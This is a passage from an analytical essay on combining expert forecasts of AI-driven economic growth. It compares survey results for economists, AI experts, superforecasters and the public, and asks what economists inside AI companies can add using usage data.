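In a panel of thirty, the engineers' large personal errors mostly cancel, while the error that economists share remains no matter how many economists join. So the larger panel should contain more engineers, even though each engineer is half as accurate as an economist by this measure. It should still include some economists, because they don't share the engineers' community error.

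Broomell and Budescu describe a similar 1978 result by Hogarth, that adding experts who lower the group's average correlation helps more than adding the most individually accurate ones.

Surveys about AI growth usually have dozens of people in each group, so by this reasoning individual skill should matter less and overlap more. But nobody knows which community has the least overlap on this question. Clemen and Winkler had more than ten years of quarterly errors from their four models and still could not estimate useful weights from the correlations.

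The results above are also averages over many forecasts. Batchelor and Dua (1995) point out in *Forecaster Diversity and the Benefits of Combining Forecasts* that combining is bound to reduce the *expected* error variance, but that the results vary considerably in practice. They therefore propose measuring the probability that combining reduces the error variance at all. That probability seems more relevant to someone who will use a panel once, for one decade.

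### What everyone may get wrong about AI growth

The most obvious possible source of shared error is that AI-driven growth has no close precedent. No economy has yet had software that can do most human work, so all forecasters have to extrapolate from something else, such as electrification or the price of computing. They may choose different comparisons, but no outcome has yet shown which ones are misleading.

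Forecasters also borrow each other's models and inputs. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports experiments on how much faster people do consulting, data analysis and management tasks with newer AI models. Each year of progress in leading models reduced the time a task takes by 8%. The paper turns this result into a forecast for the economy using Acemoglu's framework and Eloundou and colleagues' widely used estimate of the share of tasks that AI could affect. It forecasts about 20% higher productivity over a decade, compared with Acemoglu's 0.71%.

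Forecasters can share this framework and still disagree, as Aghion and Bunel did with Acemoglu. But if the true share of affected tasks is a quarter higher than they assume, every forecast that multiplies by this share will be too low by the same proportion. Forecasts built this way also leave out the same things. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* holds the mix of tasks in the economy fixed and does not model AI speeding up research, which could make its forecast too low. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) argues that adding up gains on individual tasks ignores AI's effect on the general knowledge people build up over time. If people learn less because AI answers their questions, such forecasts could instead be too high.

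Economists, engineers and policy researchers also see the same public benchmarks, including test scores and charts of how long a task AI can complete. If benchmark tasks are tidier than the work that firms need done, everyone who relies on the scores will expect AI to become useful sooner than it will. People who have never heard of a benchmark may still pick up the same error from news reports.

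GDP mostly measures what people pay for. If a free AI tutor replaces a paid one, the pupil may learn more while measured output falls. Better medical advice at no extra charge may also go uncounted. Statisticians adjust for quality in some industries but miss many gains of this kind. Forecasters who correctly foresee the benefits of AI could therefore all overestimate its effect on GDP. Asking them about GDP "as officially measured" might help a little, though few people know well how much the official figures leave out.

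Forecasters can also share errors because they answered at around the same time. Everyone in the 2026 survey answered between mid-October 2025 and the end of February 2026, so none of them could account for anything AI systems did after that.

Some of this error can move from S to C, because the line between them depends on who is on the panel. If economists and engineers both expect firms to adopt AI faster than they really will, a panel of only those two groups shares the error, so it counts toward S. If the panel also includes people who run AI adoption projects and don't make that mistake, the error belongs to two communities out of three. It then moves to C, and averaging reduces it. This seems to be the best reason for looking beyond economists and engineers.

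### Which backgrounds are usually missing

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* is one of the broader surveys, but it has no separate group for several kinds of people with relevant experience. Some of them may be among the 401 members of the public, but their answers would be averaged with everyone else's.

- **Managers who introduce AI in ordinary firms** know how long it takes to change procedures, retrain staff and get legal approval. Acemoglu's assumption about how many tasks firms will find it profitable to automate is close to their daily work. Each of them sees only one or two firms, though, and may mistake a badly run project for a general limit.
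- **People in energy and construction** know how quickly anyone can build power stations, grid connections and data centres. This matters most for the highest forecasts, because the feedback loop in the GATE model can go no faster than construction does.
- **Economic historians** know the exceptions to steady growth as well as the rule, including the Industrial Revolution and the East Asian booms. They also know how poorly people at the time understood what was happening. Many economists have learned only a simplified version of this history.
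- **People outside rich countries** know about economies where there is less office work to automate, or where electricity and internet access are unreliable. They would probably add little to a forecast of US growth, but a lot to one of world growth. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* notes that general knowledge crosses borders much more easily than the practical, local knowledge that people need to make use of it, so the effects of AI may differ between countries.

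No evidence shows that any of these groups would forecast AI growth better than economists or engineers do. The case for including them rests on the inputs they know about.

People from different backgrounds don't necessarily make different errors. The University of Michigan's *Diversity only marginally boosts accuracy of group's predictions* describes a study in which people made nine kinds of judgment, such as the score of a football game, and researchers averaged the answers of eight people at a time. On numerical questions, socially diverse groups were at most slightly more accurate than homogeneous ones. The groups differed in social characteristics, not profession, so the result doesn't rule out gains from including managers or builders. It does suggest choosing people for what they have seen, because demographic variety alone may change little.

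Something similar happens with AI models that grade other models' answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine leading models from seven model families on questions that a hundred people had also judged. The nine models' votes were worth only about two independent votes. Knowing that models come from different developers evidently tells us little about whether their errors are independent, and the same may be true of forecasters with different job titles.

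### Can a poorly informed group make the average worse?

Adding a less informed community can make the average worse, but a modest gap in knowledge is not enough on its own. If 25 people from such a community join the earlier panel of two communities of 25, which had a variance of 1.54, the larger panel does better until the variance of the new community's error reaches about 2.6 times that of the other two. This assumes that the new community's error is independent of the others and has no consistent direction. Its typical community error could therefore be about 60% larger than those of the existing communities before adding it made the average worse.

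If the newcomers simply copy one of the other communities, they double the weight on that community's error and add no new error to average over. The variance rises only slightly, from 1.54 to 1.58. The greater danger is that the panel looks broader than it is, so readers trust its forecast too much.

A consistent bias is much worse. Suppose the third community is like the others except that its forecasts are on average 4 points too high. With equal weights, the pool's average rises by 1.3 points, and its expected squared error roughly doubles, to 3.1. People who have read only dramatic headlines about AI might consistently forecast too high, and people who have tried one bad chatbot might consistently forecast too low.

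Elliott and Liao (2025) studied how much a forecaster can gain by using the best possible weights instead of a simple average. In realistic conditions the gains can be small. Where they are large, it is best to drop some of the forecasts and average the rest. This suggests that if a group might be badly informed, organisers need only decide whether to include it, not fine-tune its weight. Past errors can guide that decision for ordinary growth, but for AI-driven growth organisers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether people can explain their forecasts or have been right about earlier questions on AI.

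## Do the communities disagree more with each other than within themselves?

Forecast errors can't be measured until there are outcomes, but surveys can show how far forecasts differ between and within communities. The most detailed data come from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the survey with the matching 2.5% medians mentioned earlier. Growth forecasts usually differ more among members of the same community than between the communities' medians. The main exception is growth in the late 2040s if AI progress is rapid.

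### Who answered

Most of the survey's highly accurate forecasters, known as superforecasters, had ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence agency. To be included, economists needed a doctorate, a job as an economist and either a substantial citation count or a post at a leading institution. The survey team randomly selected research and engineering staff from AI companies with the largest or best-ranked models and from heavily funded startups.

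The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 finished the survey. The response rate was 3% for experts, about 70% for superforecasters and 29% for the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and experts received $100 an hour. There were extra prizes for well-argued reasons but none for accuracy. After checking credentials, they kept 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies and 25 policy researchers.

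The economists who took part were not typical of those invited. About a quarter had more than 20 years' experience, compared with 57% of the economists the researchers drew from, and 35% were from North America, compared with 55%. Only two came from the list of well-known economists, which included Nobel laureates. The researchers gave more weight to economists from under-represented career stages and continents, which lowered the growth forecasts slightly. This weighting can't correct for differences in belief between the economists who answered and those with the same experience and continent who didn't. The other groups were too small to reweight.

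Most of the results combine AI company staff and policy researchers into one group of 52 "AI experts". Nearly half of this group works at think tanks and similar organisations, so the group's median does not represent the view of AI companies.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Respondents gave probabilities for three descriptions of what AI can do by the end of 2030.

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
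- **Moderate:** AI can handle almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and can shorten years of research to months or days.

An ability counts only if AI can use it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The scenarios do not specify how widely firms use these abilities.

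| Average probability | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI experts | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| Public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

The group averages are never more than seven percentage points apart. Individuals within each group differ much more. The middle half of the economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 17% to 60%, and the range for AI experts was almost identical.

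### The growth forecasts

Each person then forecast annual GDP growth both unconditionally, giving their all-things-considered view, and conditionally, assuming that one of the scenarios comes true. The table gives each group's median, with the range of the middle half of its forecasts in brackets.

| GDP growth per year | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
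| 2025–2029, unconditional | 2.5% (2.0–3.0) | 2.5% (2.1–3.2) | 2.5% (2.3–2.9) | 2.4% (2.0–3.0) |
| 2025–2029, if rapid | 3.3% (2.9–4.5) | 3.7% (3.0–6.0) | 3.7% (3.0–5.0) | 3.5% (3.0–5.0) |
| 2045–2049, unconditional | 2.5% (2.0–3.0) | 3.0% (2.1–5.5) | 2.5% (2.2–3.1) | 3.0% (2.0–4.0) |
| 2045–2049, if rapid | 3.5% (3.0–4.5) | 5.3% (3.1–10.0) | 4.0% (2.6–5.0) | 4.5% (3.1–7.0) |

In the first row, the medians nearly coincide, while the middle half of economists' forecasts spans a full percentage point. The medians differ clearly only in the last row, where the AI experts' median is 1.8 points above the economists'. But a quarter of the AI experts expect 10% or more, and another quarter expect 3.1% or less, which is below the economists' median. Only 47 AI experts answered, so their median is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.5% to 7.0% and overlaps slightly with the economists'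 interval of 3.0% to 4.0%.

The economists' last figure is so low partly because they expect many people to stop working. If progress is rapid, their median forecast for growth in output per hour or worker is 4.0% a year in the late 2040s, but they expect the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62.6% to 55%.

The written reasons were also broadly similar across groups. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* lists slow and uneven adoption, an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of power and chips among the economists' reasons for expecting modest growth. Some added that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. Respondents whose growth forecasts were in the top fifth tended to write about scientific breakthroughs instead. Superforecasters relied most on past growth rates, and policy researchers mentioned a possible AI investment bubble more often than any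 other group.

### Separating disagreement from uncertainty

A wide spread of possible outcomes can mean that people disagree, or that each of them is unsure. To separate the two, the researchers asked each person for a median, a low estimate and a high estimate. Growth should have a 10% chance of falling below the low estimate and a 10% chance of exceeding the high estimate. The researchers then split the variance as follows.

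1. They fitted a bell curve to each person's unconditional answers and another to the same person's answers for the rapid scenario.
2. From the two curves and the person's probability of rapid progress, they worked out what the person must expect if progress is *not* rapid. This puts the slow and moderate scenarios into one bundle.
3. They considered a random draw: first a scenario, using the group's average odds, then a person, then a growth rate from that person's curve for the scenario. People who gave a scenario more probability have a greater chance of selection within it.
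4. They split the variance of these draws into four parts.

The second step fails when someone's answers contradict each other. For this reason, the researchers dropped about a tenth of the economists' growth forecasts and nearly 40% of the public's.

They illustrate the last step with two imaginary forecasters. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations.

| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise |
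| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecaster A | 40% | 8.0% ± 0.9 | 2.0% ± 0.6 |
| Forecaster B | 10% | 6.0% ± 0.9 | 2.4% ± 0.6 |

The average chance of rapid progress is 25%. Each forecaster's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario contributes

0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.6² = 0.47

Next comes their disagreement about growth within a scenario. A gave the rapid scenario four times as much probability as B did, so A gets a weight of 0.8 there and B gets 0.2. The variance of their two means is 0.8 × 0.2 × (8 − 6)² = 0.64. In the other scenario the weights are 0.4 and 0.6 and the variance is 0.04. Averaging over the scenarios gives

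0.25 × 0.64 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.19

The rest comes from the difference between scenarios. With the same weights, average growth is 7.6% if progress is rapid and 2.24% otherwise, which contributes

0.25 × 0.75 × (7.6 − 2.24)² = 5.39

Some of this 5.39 comes from disagreement about the odds. If both forecasters accepted the averages of 7.6% and 2.24% but kept their own odds, A would expect 4.4% growth overall and B would expect 2.8%. The variance of those two numbers is 0.65. The remaining 4.74 comes from each forecaster's uncertainty about which scenario will happen.

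Of the total of 6.05, 11% comes from disagreement about which scenario will occur and 3% from disagreement about growth within a scenario. These two people mainly disagree about AI. The real respondents gave a very different result for growth in 2025–2029.

| Share of variance | Unsure about growth within a scenario | Disagree about growth within a scenario | Unsure which scenario | Disagree about which scenario |
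| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economists | 78.7% | 16.1% | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| AI experts | 79.7% | 14.3% | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| Superforecasters | 83.1% | 10.8% | 5.6% | 0.5% |
| Public | 75.5% | 17.5% | 6.3% | 0.8% |

About 84% of the variance in the economists' forecasts comes from each person's own uncertainty (the first and third columns). Learning that AI progress will not be rapid would reduce the pooled standard deviation only from 1.49 points to 1.36. The published discussion focuses on economists, but the pattern is the same in the other groups.

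By 2045–2049, disagreement within scenarios has grown to 19% of the variance for economists and 31% for AI experts. Disagreement about which scenario will occur remains below 0.5% of the variance in every group.

### How much do the communities add?

Judging by the same results, the difference between economists and AI experts accounts for only a small part of the variance. For growth in 2045–2049, the pooled variance is 4.69 for economists and 5.23 for AI experts. If the two groups had the same average forecast, the combined variance would be about 4.92, the average of the two weighted by group size. It is actually 5.03. The extra 0.11 comes from the difference between their average forecasts, and is about 2% of the total variance and 8% of the disagreement between individuals. For 2025–2029, the same calculation gives practically zero.

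This affects how much a panel would gain from recruiting from more communities. The two groups' average forecasts for 2045–2049 differ by about 0.7 percentage points. If differences between forecasts are a fair guide to differences between errors, the variance of the community error, C, is about 0.2 and that of the personal errors, I, is about 1.2, compared with 1 and 2 in the earlier example. With S still at 1, spreading fifty people over five communities instead of one would reduce the error variance by 13%, compared with 39% in that example. This estimate is very rough because it is based on only two groups, and the researchers' method probably makes it too low. They counted any growth above 10% as 10% to stop a few extreme answers from dominating the variance, but some AI experts forecast much higher growth.

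### Is the dispute about AI or about economics?

Cunningham concluded from the published forecasts that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". On this view, forecasters mostly agree on what a given level of AI would do to the economy, but disagree on whether AI will reach that level. The survey's researchers conclude that the disagreement is mainly about the economics, since 16.1% is far larger than 0.3%. They also compared economists who gave the rapid scenario an above-median probability with those who gave it a lower one. The first group forecast only slightly higher growth, and the two groups' forecasts overlapped a great deal.

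The most direct test of Cunningham's claim comes from economists' forecasts when they were told to assume very capable AI. Their median growth forecast rose only to 3.3% for the 2020s and 3.5% for the late 2040s. If they disagreed with AI insiders only about AI, their forecasts should have moved much closer to the insiders'. Unless they failed to take the scenario seriously, many economists disagree with the insiders about the economics too.

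The 0.3% is weaker evidence than it looks. Disagreement about the scenario affects growth forecasts only to the extent that the scenarios differ in growth. Its contribution to the variance is

variance of people's odds × (growth if rapid − growth otherwise)²

The probabilities economists assign to rapid progress have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points, and economists expect rapid progress to add about one percentage point to growth. Disagreement about the scenario's probability therefore contributes 0.08² × 1², or about 0.006, to a total variance of 2.2. If economists kept the same probabilities but expected rapid progress to add ten points, this disagreement would contribute about 0.64, or roughly 5% of the new total. Disagreement within scenarios, if it stayed the same size, would fall to about 2.5% of that total. The small share therefore mainly reflects how little growth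 economists expect from rapid AI progress, and doesn't show that they agree about AI.

Several features of the survey may also have kept the growth gap small or hidden disagreement about AI.

- The first set of growth forecasts covers 2025 to 2029, but the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030. Most of those years would pass before AI reached the rapid scenario. The later forecasts avoid this problem.
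- The scenarios don't describe AI after 2030. Two people who both assume rapid progress can still disagree about AI in 2045, and the split counts this as disagreement about growth within a scenario.
- The slow and moderate scenarios are in one bundle, although respondents disagreed strongly about which of the two was more likely. This matters less than one might expect. Economists' median forecasts for the two scenarios are only 0.6 points apart, so moving this disagreement to the other side would shift only one or two of the 16.1 percentage points.
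- Each scenario combines several abilities, so people may have imagined different kinds of AI. The written reasons suggest that those who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.
- The survey's web pages displayed past growth rates prominently. The researchers accept that this may have kept forecasts too close to history.

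Bayesian Investor, a superforecaster who took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, makes some of the same complaints in the blog post *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026). The blogger expects growth of 32% a year between 2030 and 2050 and gives rapid progress a 49% chance. Under either moderate or rapid progress, the blogger expects AI and robots to replace most human labour during the 2030s, so which of those scenarios occurs makes little difference to the forecast for 2050. Bayesian Investor also questions whether one can separate what AI can do from how fast it spreads, because sufficiently capable AI could start and run new companies even if existing ones were slow to adopt it. This seems right for the 2040s, in which case an economist who expects slow adoption may partly be expecting less capable AI.

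The blogger attributes most of the disagreement about 2030 to different views of how fast AI spreads, which is close to the researchers' conclusion.

### Swapping the forecasts

A simple calculation tests both claims without the variance split. Multiply each scenario's probability by the growth expected in it, and add up the results. For economists and 2025–2029, this gives

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.14 × 3.3 = 2.5%

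Averaging medians this way is only an approximation, but the result matches the economists' unconditional median. The next step is to swap the odds and growth forecasts between economists and AI experts.

| Odds from | Growth in each scenario from | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economists | Economists | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| AI experts | Economists | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Economists | AI experts | 2.8% | 3.6% |
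| AI experts | AI experts | 2.8% | 3.7% |

Replacing the economists' growth forecasts with those of the AI experts removes nearly all of the difference between the groups, while replacing their odds changes almost nothing. The researchers' conclusion holds among the people who took the survey.

However, the AI experts in the survey had almost the same odds as the economists, and the people Cunningham had in mind are much more confident about AI. Suppose someone gives the three scenarios 10%, 30% and 60%. With the economists' growth forecasts for 2025–2029, the result is

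0.10 × 2.0 + 0.30 × 2.6 + 0.60 × 3.3 = 3.0%

Under the economists' estimates of how rapid AI progress would affect growth, even strong confidence in such progress raises a growth forecast by only half a percentage point. To reach a forecast like those at the top of Cunningham's list, a person must also expect rapid AI to add much more growth than those estimates imply. One economist in the survey gave 20% growth as the best case for 2050. The next table uses that figure for the rapid scenario and otherwise keeps the economists' medians for 2045–2049.

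| | Rapid AI brings 3.5% growth | Rapid AI brings 20% growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Economists' odds (14% for rapid) | 2.6% | 4.9% |
| Confident odds (60% for rapid) | 3.1% | 13.0% |

Changing only the odds adds 0.5 points, and changing only the growth forecast adds 2.3. Changing both adds more than 10, because the two multiply. Someone who already expects 20% growth from rapid AI could reasonably say that everything depends on how likely such AI is, since changing the odds alone raises that person's forecast from 4.9% to 13.0%. An economist who expects 3.5% could just as reasonably say that the odds hardly matter. Cunningham is therefore too quick to set the economics aside, and the survey can't show that the most optimistic insiders and the economists agree about AI.

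### The same questions in a second survey

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts who make monthly forecasts about AI. The panel is due to run for three years. In February 2026, its members and separate groups of superforecasters and the public answered a shorter version of the economic survey. The table compares group medians.

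| | Chance of rapid progress: survey | Panel | Growth in 2045–2049 if rapid: survey | Panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economists | 10% | 20% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| AI experts | 15% | 23% | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| Computer scientists | | 15% | | 5.5% |
| Superforecasters | 10% | 15% | 4.0% | 3.4% |
| Public | 19% | 20% | 4.5% | 5.0% |

The panel's economists thought rapid progress twice as likely as the survey's economists did. Yet both groups' median forecast for growth in 2025–2029 was 2.5%, as was that of the panel's AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. This can happen because, in the swap calculation, moving ten percentage points of probability from the slow scenario to the rapid one adds only 0.13 points to the economists' forecast. The economists may have differed on rapid progress because expectations of AI rose over the winter, since most of the survey's answers were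 probably older than the panel's, but the panel also recruited its members differently.

The panel gives somewhat more support to the idea that communities differ. Its computer scientists, a group missing from the first survey, had a median forecast of 3.0% for 2025–2029. If progress is rapid, their median was 5.0%, compared with 3.0% for the economists. The middle half of these rapid-progress forecasts ranged from 3.5% to 9.3% among computer scientists and from 2.8% to 4.8% among economists, so a typical computer scientist's forecast was higher than most economists'. For 2045–2049, however, the middle half of the rapid-progress forecasts from the panel's 126 AI experts ranged from 3.7% to 11.1%, a much wider spread than the two-point gap between their median and the economists'.

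Neither survey includes many people from the leading laboratories. Of the 76 industry experts who completed the panel's first three rounds, only 20 worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

### What prominent economists say

The famous economists missing from the first survey answer polls by the Clark Center, a research centre at the University of Chicago's business school. It asks a standing panel whether they agree with a statement and how confident they are. *AI and Growth* includes the statement that adopting AI will substantially raise growth in income per person in the US and Western Europe within ten years. In response, Acemoglu cited "huge uncertainty" and said that the necessary applications did not exist yet and would take time to perfect and adopt.

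In an earlier Clark Center poll, economists responded to the statement that a decade of AI use would substantially raise growth over the following *two* decades. Barry Eichengreen, an economic historian at Berkeley, thought that timing was about right, given how long earlier technologies took to have an effect. Eric Maskin, a Nobel laureate at Harvard, expected a very substantial increase eventually, though perhaps not within ten years. Richard Thaler, another laureate, asked why AI should raise growth when the internet and smartphones had not. Caroline Hoxby of Stanford wrote that she was confident the outcome was uncertain.

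The panel is also unsure about employment. Chicago Booth's *Even Economists Aren't Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026) reports a May poll on whether AI will substantially raise unemployment in advanced countries over ten years. Almost two-thirds of the answers, weighted by confidence, were "uncertain".

These polls fit the survey's finding that personal uncertainty is large, and the comments show that economists disagree with each other. The polls don't measure that disagreement in percentage points, because each economist decides what "substantial" means. Someone who expects an extra half point of growth might agree with the statement, while someone who expects a full point might not. The polls also don't compare economists with anyone else.

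### Where embedded economists are in the data

None of these surveys reports the forecasts of embedded economists separately. The economic survey classifies anyone with an economics doctorate who works at a leading AI company as an economist, so any such person's answers are mixed with those of academics. It sought researchers and engineers for its AI industry group. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel also groups its results by field, and 54 of its first 68 economists were professors, so at most 14 could have been working mainly for a company. The Clark Center's panel consists almost entirely of university professors.

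If enough embedded economists took part, it would be easy to average their forecasts separately. Comparing that average with those for academic economists and for engineers at the same companies would show which group they resemble more, both in the odds they give for AI progress and in the growth they expect from it.

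## What can an economist inside an AI company add?

Several economists inside AI companies have published models, estimates and opinions about AI-driven growth. The case for seeking them out is that forecasting this growth requires a view of both what AI will be able to do and how an economy will absorb it, and few people know much about both.

### The case for people who span communities

Korinek split the problem into three parts when talking to Axios: what AI can do, how widely it spreads, and how much more productive it makes the people who use it. The three multiply, so errors in them compound. In the lowest of Korinek and colleagues' published 2030 scenarios, AI affects 20% of work, people use it for 20% of that work, and the productivity gain on each task is 0.30 (measured as a logarithm). In the highest scenario, the figures are 50%, 60% and 0.80. Each input differs by a factor of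 3 or less, but their product differs by a factor of 20, and so does the effect on GDP, which is 1.6% in the lowest scenario and 32.4% in the highest.

Engineers can better judge the first input, and economists have studied the second for earlier technologies. Clark and Korinek both treat adoption as the deciding factor in Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact…* (2026). The article also reports that AI experts expect faster adoption than economists do.

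Someone who knows both fields might also see how the inputs depend on each other. Suppose an engineer knows that the next models will be able to connect themselves to a firm's old software, and an economist knows that this kind of work slowed the spread of earlier technologies. Together, these facts suggest that AI will spread faster than history implies. If the engineer and the economist forecast separately, neither forecast includes that conclusion, and averaging them can't add it.

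Embedded economists may also see evidence that outsiders don't, such as records of how people use AI, unreleased models, and what business customers are doing. Anthropic's advertisement for a research economist, copied in Teal's *Transformative AI Research Economist, Economic Research*, describes analysing millions of real interactions with AI.

### Half economist, half engineer

In the three-part error formula, suppose an embedded economist has absorbed half of each community's outlook and carries the average of the two communities' errors:

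error = part shared by everyone + ½ economists' part + ½ engineers' part + personal part

Halving an error divides its variance by four, so the two community parts together contribute C/4 + C/4, or C/2. A panel of n such people has an average error with variance

S + C/2 + I/n

A panel split evenly between economists and engineers has the same variance. The table uses the earlier values of S = 1, C = 1 and I = 2.

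| Panel | Variance of the average error |
| --- | --- |
| One economist | 4.00 |
| One half-and-half person | 3.50 |
| One economist and one engineer | 2.50 |
| 25 economists and 25 engineers | 1.54 |
| 50 half-and-half people | 1.54 |
| 50 half-and-half people who also share an error of their own (variance 0.5) | 2.04 |
| 50 half-and-half people whose information removes half of S | 1.04 |

For a reader who has time for only one opinion, someone who draws equally on both communities' outlooks is a better choice than an ordinary economist. In a large panel, such people add nothing that 25 people from each community don't already supply, and they may be worse. If they have taken on 80% of one community's outlook and 20% of the other's, the variance for fifty of them rises to 1.72, and the panel's organiser can't see each person's mixture. Economists embedded at one company also share data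 and colleagues, which can give them a shared error of their own. If that error has a modest variance of 0.5, fifty of them are no better than fifty people from one ordinary community.

In the last row, economists inside an AI company know something that corrects half of the error everyone else shares, and fifty of them do about as well as fifty people from fifty different communities. But if the company publishes what they know, economists and engineers elsewhere can make the same correction, and the ordinary mixed panel also reaches 1.04. The benefit then comes from the data, and it makes little difference whether the panel includes the people who collected them.

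An economist inside an AI company could also add better judgement, if they know which community to trust on which question. Suppose that economists and engineers both make errors about capabilities and about absorption, and that these errors add up. Engineers' error variance is 0.1 on capabilities and 0.9 on absorption, and economists' is the reverse. Averaging the two communities' forecasts leaves a community error variance of 0.5, as before. Taking capabilities from the engineers and absorption from the economists reduces it to 0.2, but the opposite choice raises it to 1.8, so the economist has to choose correctly about 81% of the time to match the plain average. If the worse community's variance on each question is less than three times the better one's, averaging beats even the right choice.

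### What company data can show

The best-known growth estimate from company data is *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, which Anthropic published in November 2025. Claude is the company's AI assistant, and the researchers used it to judge its own usefulness:

1. For each of 100,000 conversations, Claude estimated how long a professional would need for the task without AI, and how long it took with AI. The averages implied that a task of about 1.4 hours took 80% less time.
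2. The researchers matched the conversations to a government catalogue of work tasks and took the median for each task.
3. They weighted each task's gain by the share of an occupation's time that it takes up and by the occupation's share of all US wages. Tasks that did not appear in the sample counted as zero.
4. They assumed that the whole economy would adopt AI of the present standard over ten years.

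The result was an extra 1.8 percentage points of annual growth in output per worker, or 1.1 points of growth in total factor productivity (TFP). Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics and a co-author, told TIME that in economic models like this one, growth in output per worker equals GDP growth if the labour supply stays fixed. Anthropic did not offer the 1.8 points as a prediction, because the calculation leaves out improvements in AI models and uneven adoption.

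Claude's estimates of how long tasks take are somewhat informative. On 1,000 software tasks with recorded completion times, its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the real times, compared with 0.50 for developers who knew the code. But a conversation doesn't show how long people spend afterwards checking and repairing the answer. Earlier randomised trials found savings of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and in one case AI made people slower.

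Anthropic later cut the estimate to about 1.0 points by allowing for tasks on which Claude fails, according to Gend's *ChatGPT, Claude and Productivity*. For the starting point of their September 2026 scenarios, the company's economists, Korinek and colleagues, set the gain per task at 0.30 to 0.45, about a quarter of the 1.6 that the conversations implied. This is a time saving of 26% to 36% instead of 80%. They relied on field trials and studies of leading firms for this input, although they had the best access to the conversations. Putting those gains into the 2025 calculation and changing nothing else would reduce the result from 1.8 points a year to roughly 0.3 to 0.5, which is close to the OECD's range.

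Other evidence from inside AI companies also points to time savings below 80%. In a survey, engineers and researchers at Anthropic reported using Claude in 60% of their work and being 50% more productive. If the whole gain came from that 60%, they saved roughly half the time on that work. On a World Economic Forum podcast, Google's chief economist, Fabien Curto Millet, described a randomised trial in which the company's software engineers finished realistic tasks in 21% less time with AI.

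The September paper gives a fair idea of how much of a growth model company data can fill in.

| Input | Value in mid-2026 | Main evidence | Assumed for 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of work that AI affects | 14% | Claude usage by occupation | 20%, 30% or 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 10% | Census Bureau survey of firms | 20%, 40% or 60% |
| Time saved per task | 26% to 36% | Field trials and leading firms | 26%, 36% or 55% |
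| Share of AI use that is automation | 50% to 90% | Claude usage, at the low end | Same as in 2026 |

Claude's records supply the first input but not the second, because a company can see only its own customers, not firms that use another product or none. Inside access also helps with the last input. For example, about half of the use on Claude's public website looks like handing over a task entirely, compared with three-quarters of the use by businesses that build Claude into their own software.

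The values in the right-hand column are assumptions. All three scenarios start from the same readings for the first two inputs, so even perfect readings would not tell us whether growth in 2030 will be 2.4% or 15.4%. A series of readings over time would help. Anthropic's economists told Axios that the next year or two could reveal which path the economy is on, and during that time they may see the change in their records before it appears in official statistics.

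Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research team for a time and left in May 2026, doubts that usage data can show what people most want to know. Tiku (2026) reported in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* that Mishkin had to explain to policymakers at a summit in India that a worker's conversations with ChatGPT are only partial evidence and don't show whether an AI agent is about to replace an outsourced worker. To learn that, one has to watch a company redesign its whole workflow so that it no longer needs the worker.

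Mishkin's objection was about jobs, but it also applies to growth. If a lawyer uses AI to finish a contract an hour early and then goes home, usage data show a large time saving but GDP doesn't rise. A firm that reorganises around AI might gain far more than the total time saved in its employees' conversations. Usage data could therefore overstate or understate AI's effect on growth. In its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged a version of this problem, writing that it had lacked visibility into Claude's effects outside users' sessions. It began surveying users in April to fill the gap, and they reported that AI could do more of their work than the usage measure for their occupation suggested.

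Even the first input in the table is less certain than it looks. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of which jobs AI affects (summarised in Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘We are driving in the fog’*). Two use records of real conversations, and the others use expert ratings, ChatGPT's ratings or job advertisements. The measures differ most for the jobs that people consider most at risk, such as telemarketers and tax preparers.

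Seeing unreleased models early helps short-range forecasts more than long-range ones. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every seven months, as METR found in 2025, a six-month head start covers less than one doubling, while a forecast five years ahead has to cover eight or nine. Early access could noticeably improve a forecast for next year but would hardly affect one for the 2040s. Anthropic (2026) said in its *Economic Policy Framework* that it can't forecast capabilities with confidence even a few years ahead.

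### Do they know which side to trust?

Anthropic's economists have tried to find where AI insiders and everyone else disagree. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) compared the answers of the company's staff with those of the 10,980 US adults in the survey behind the September scenarios. About 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of staff and 26% of other adults say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI.

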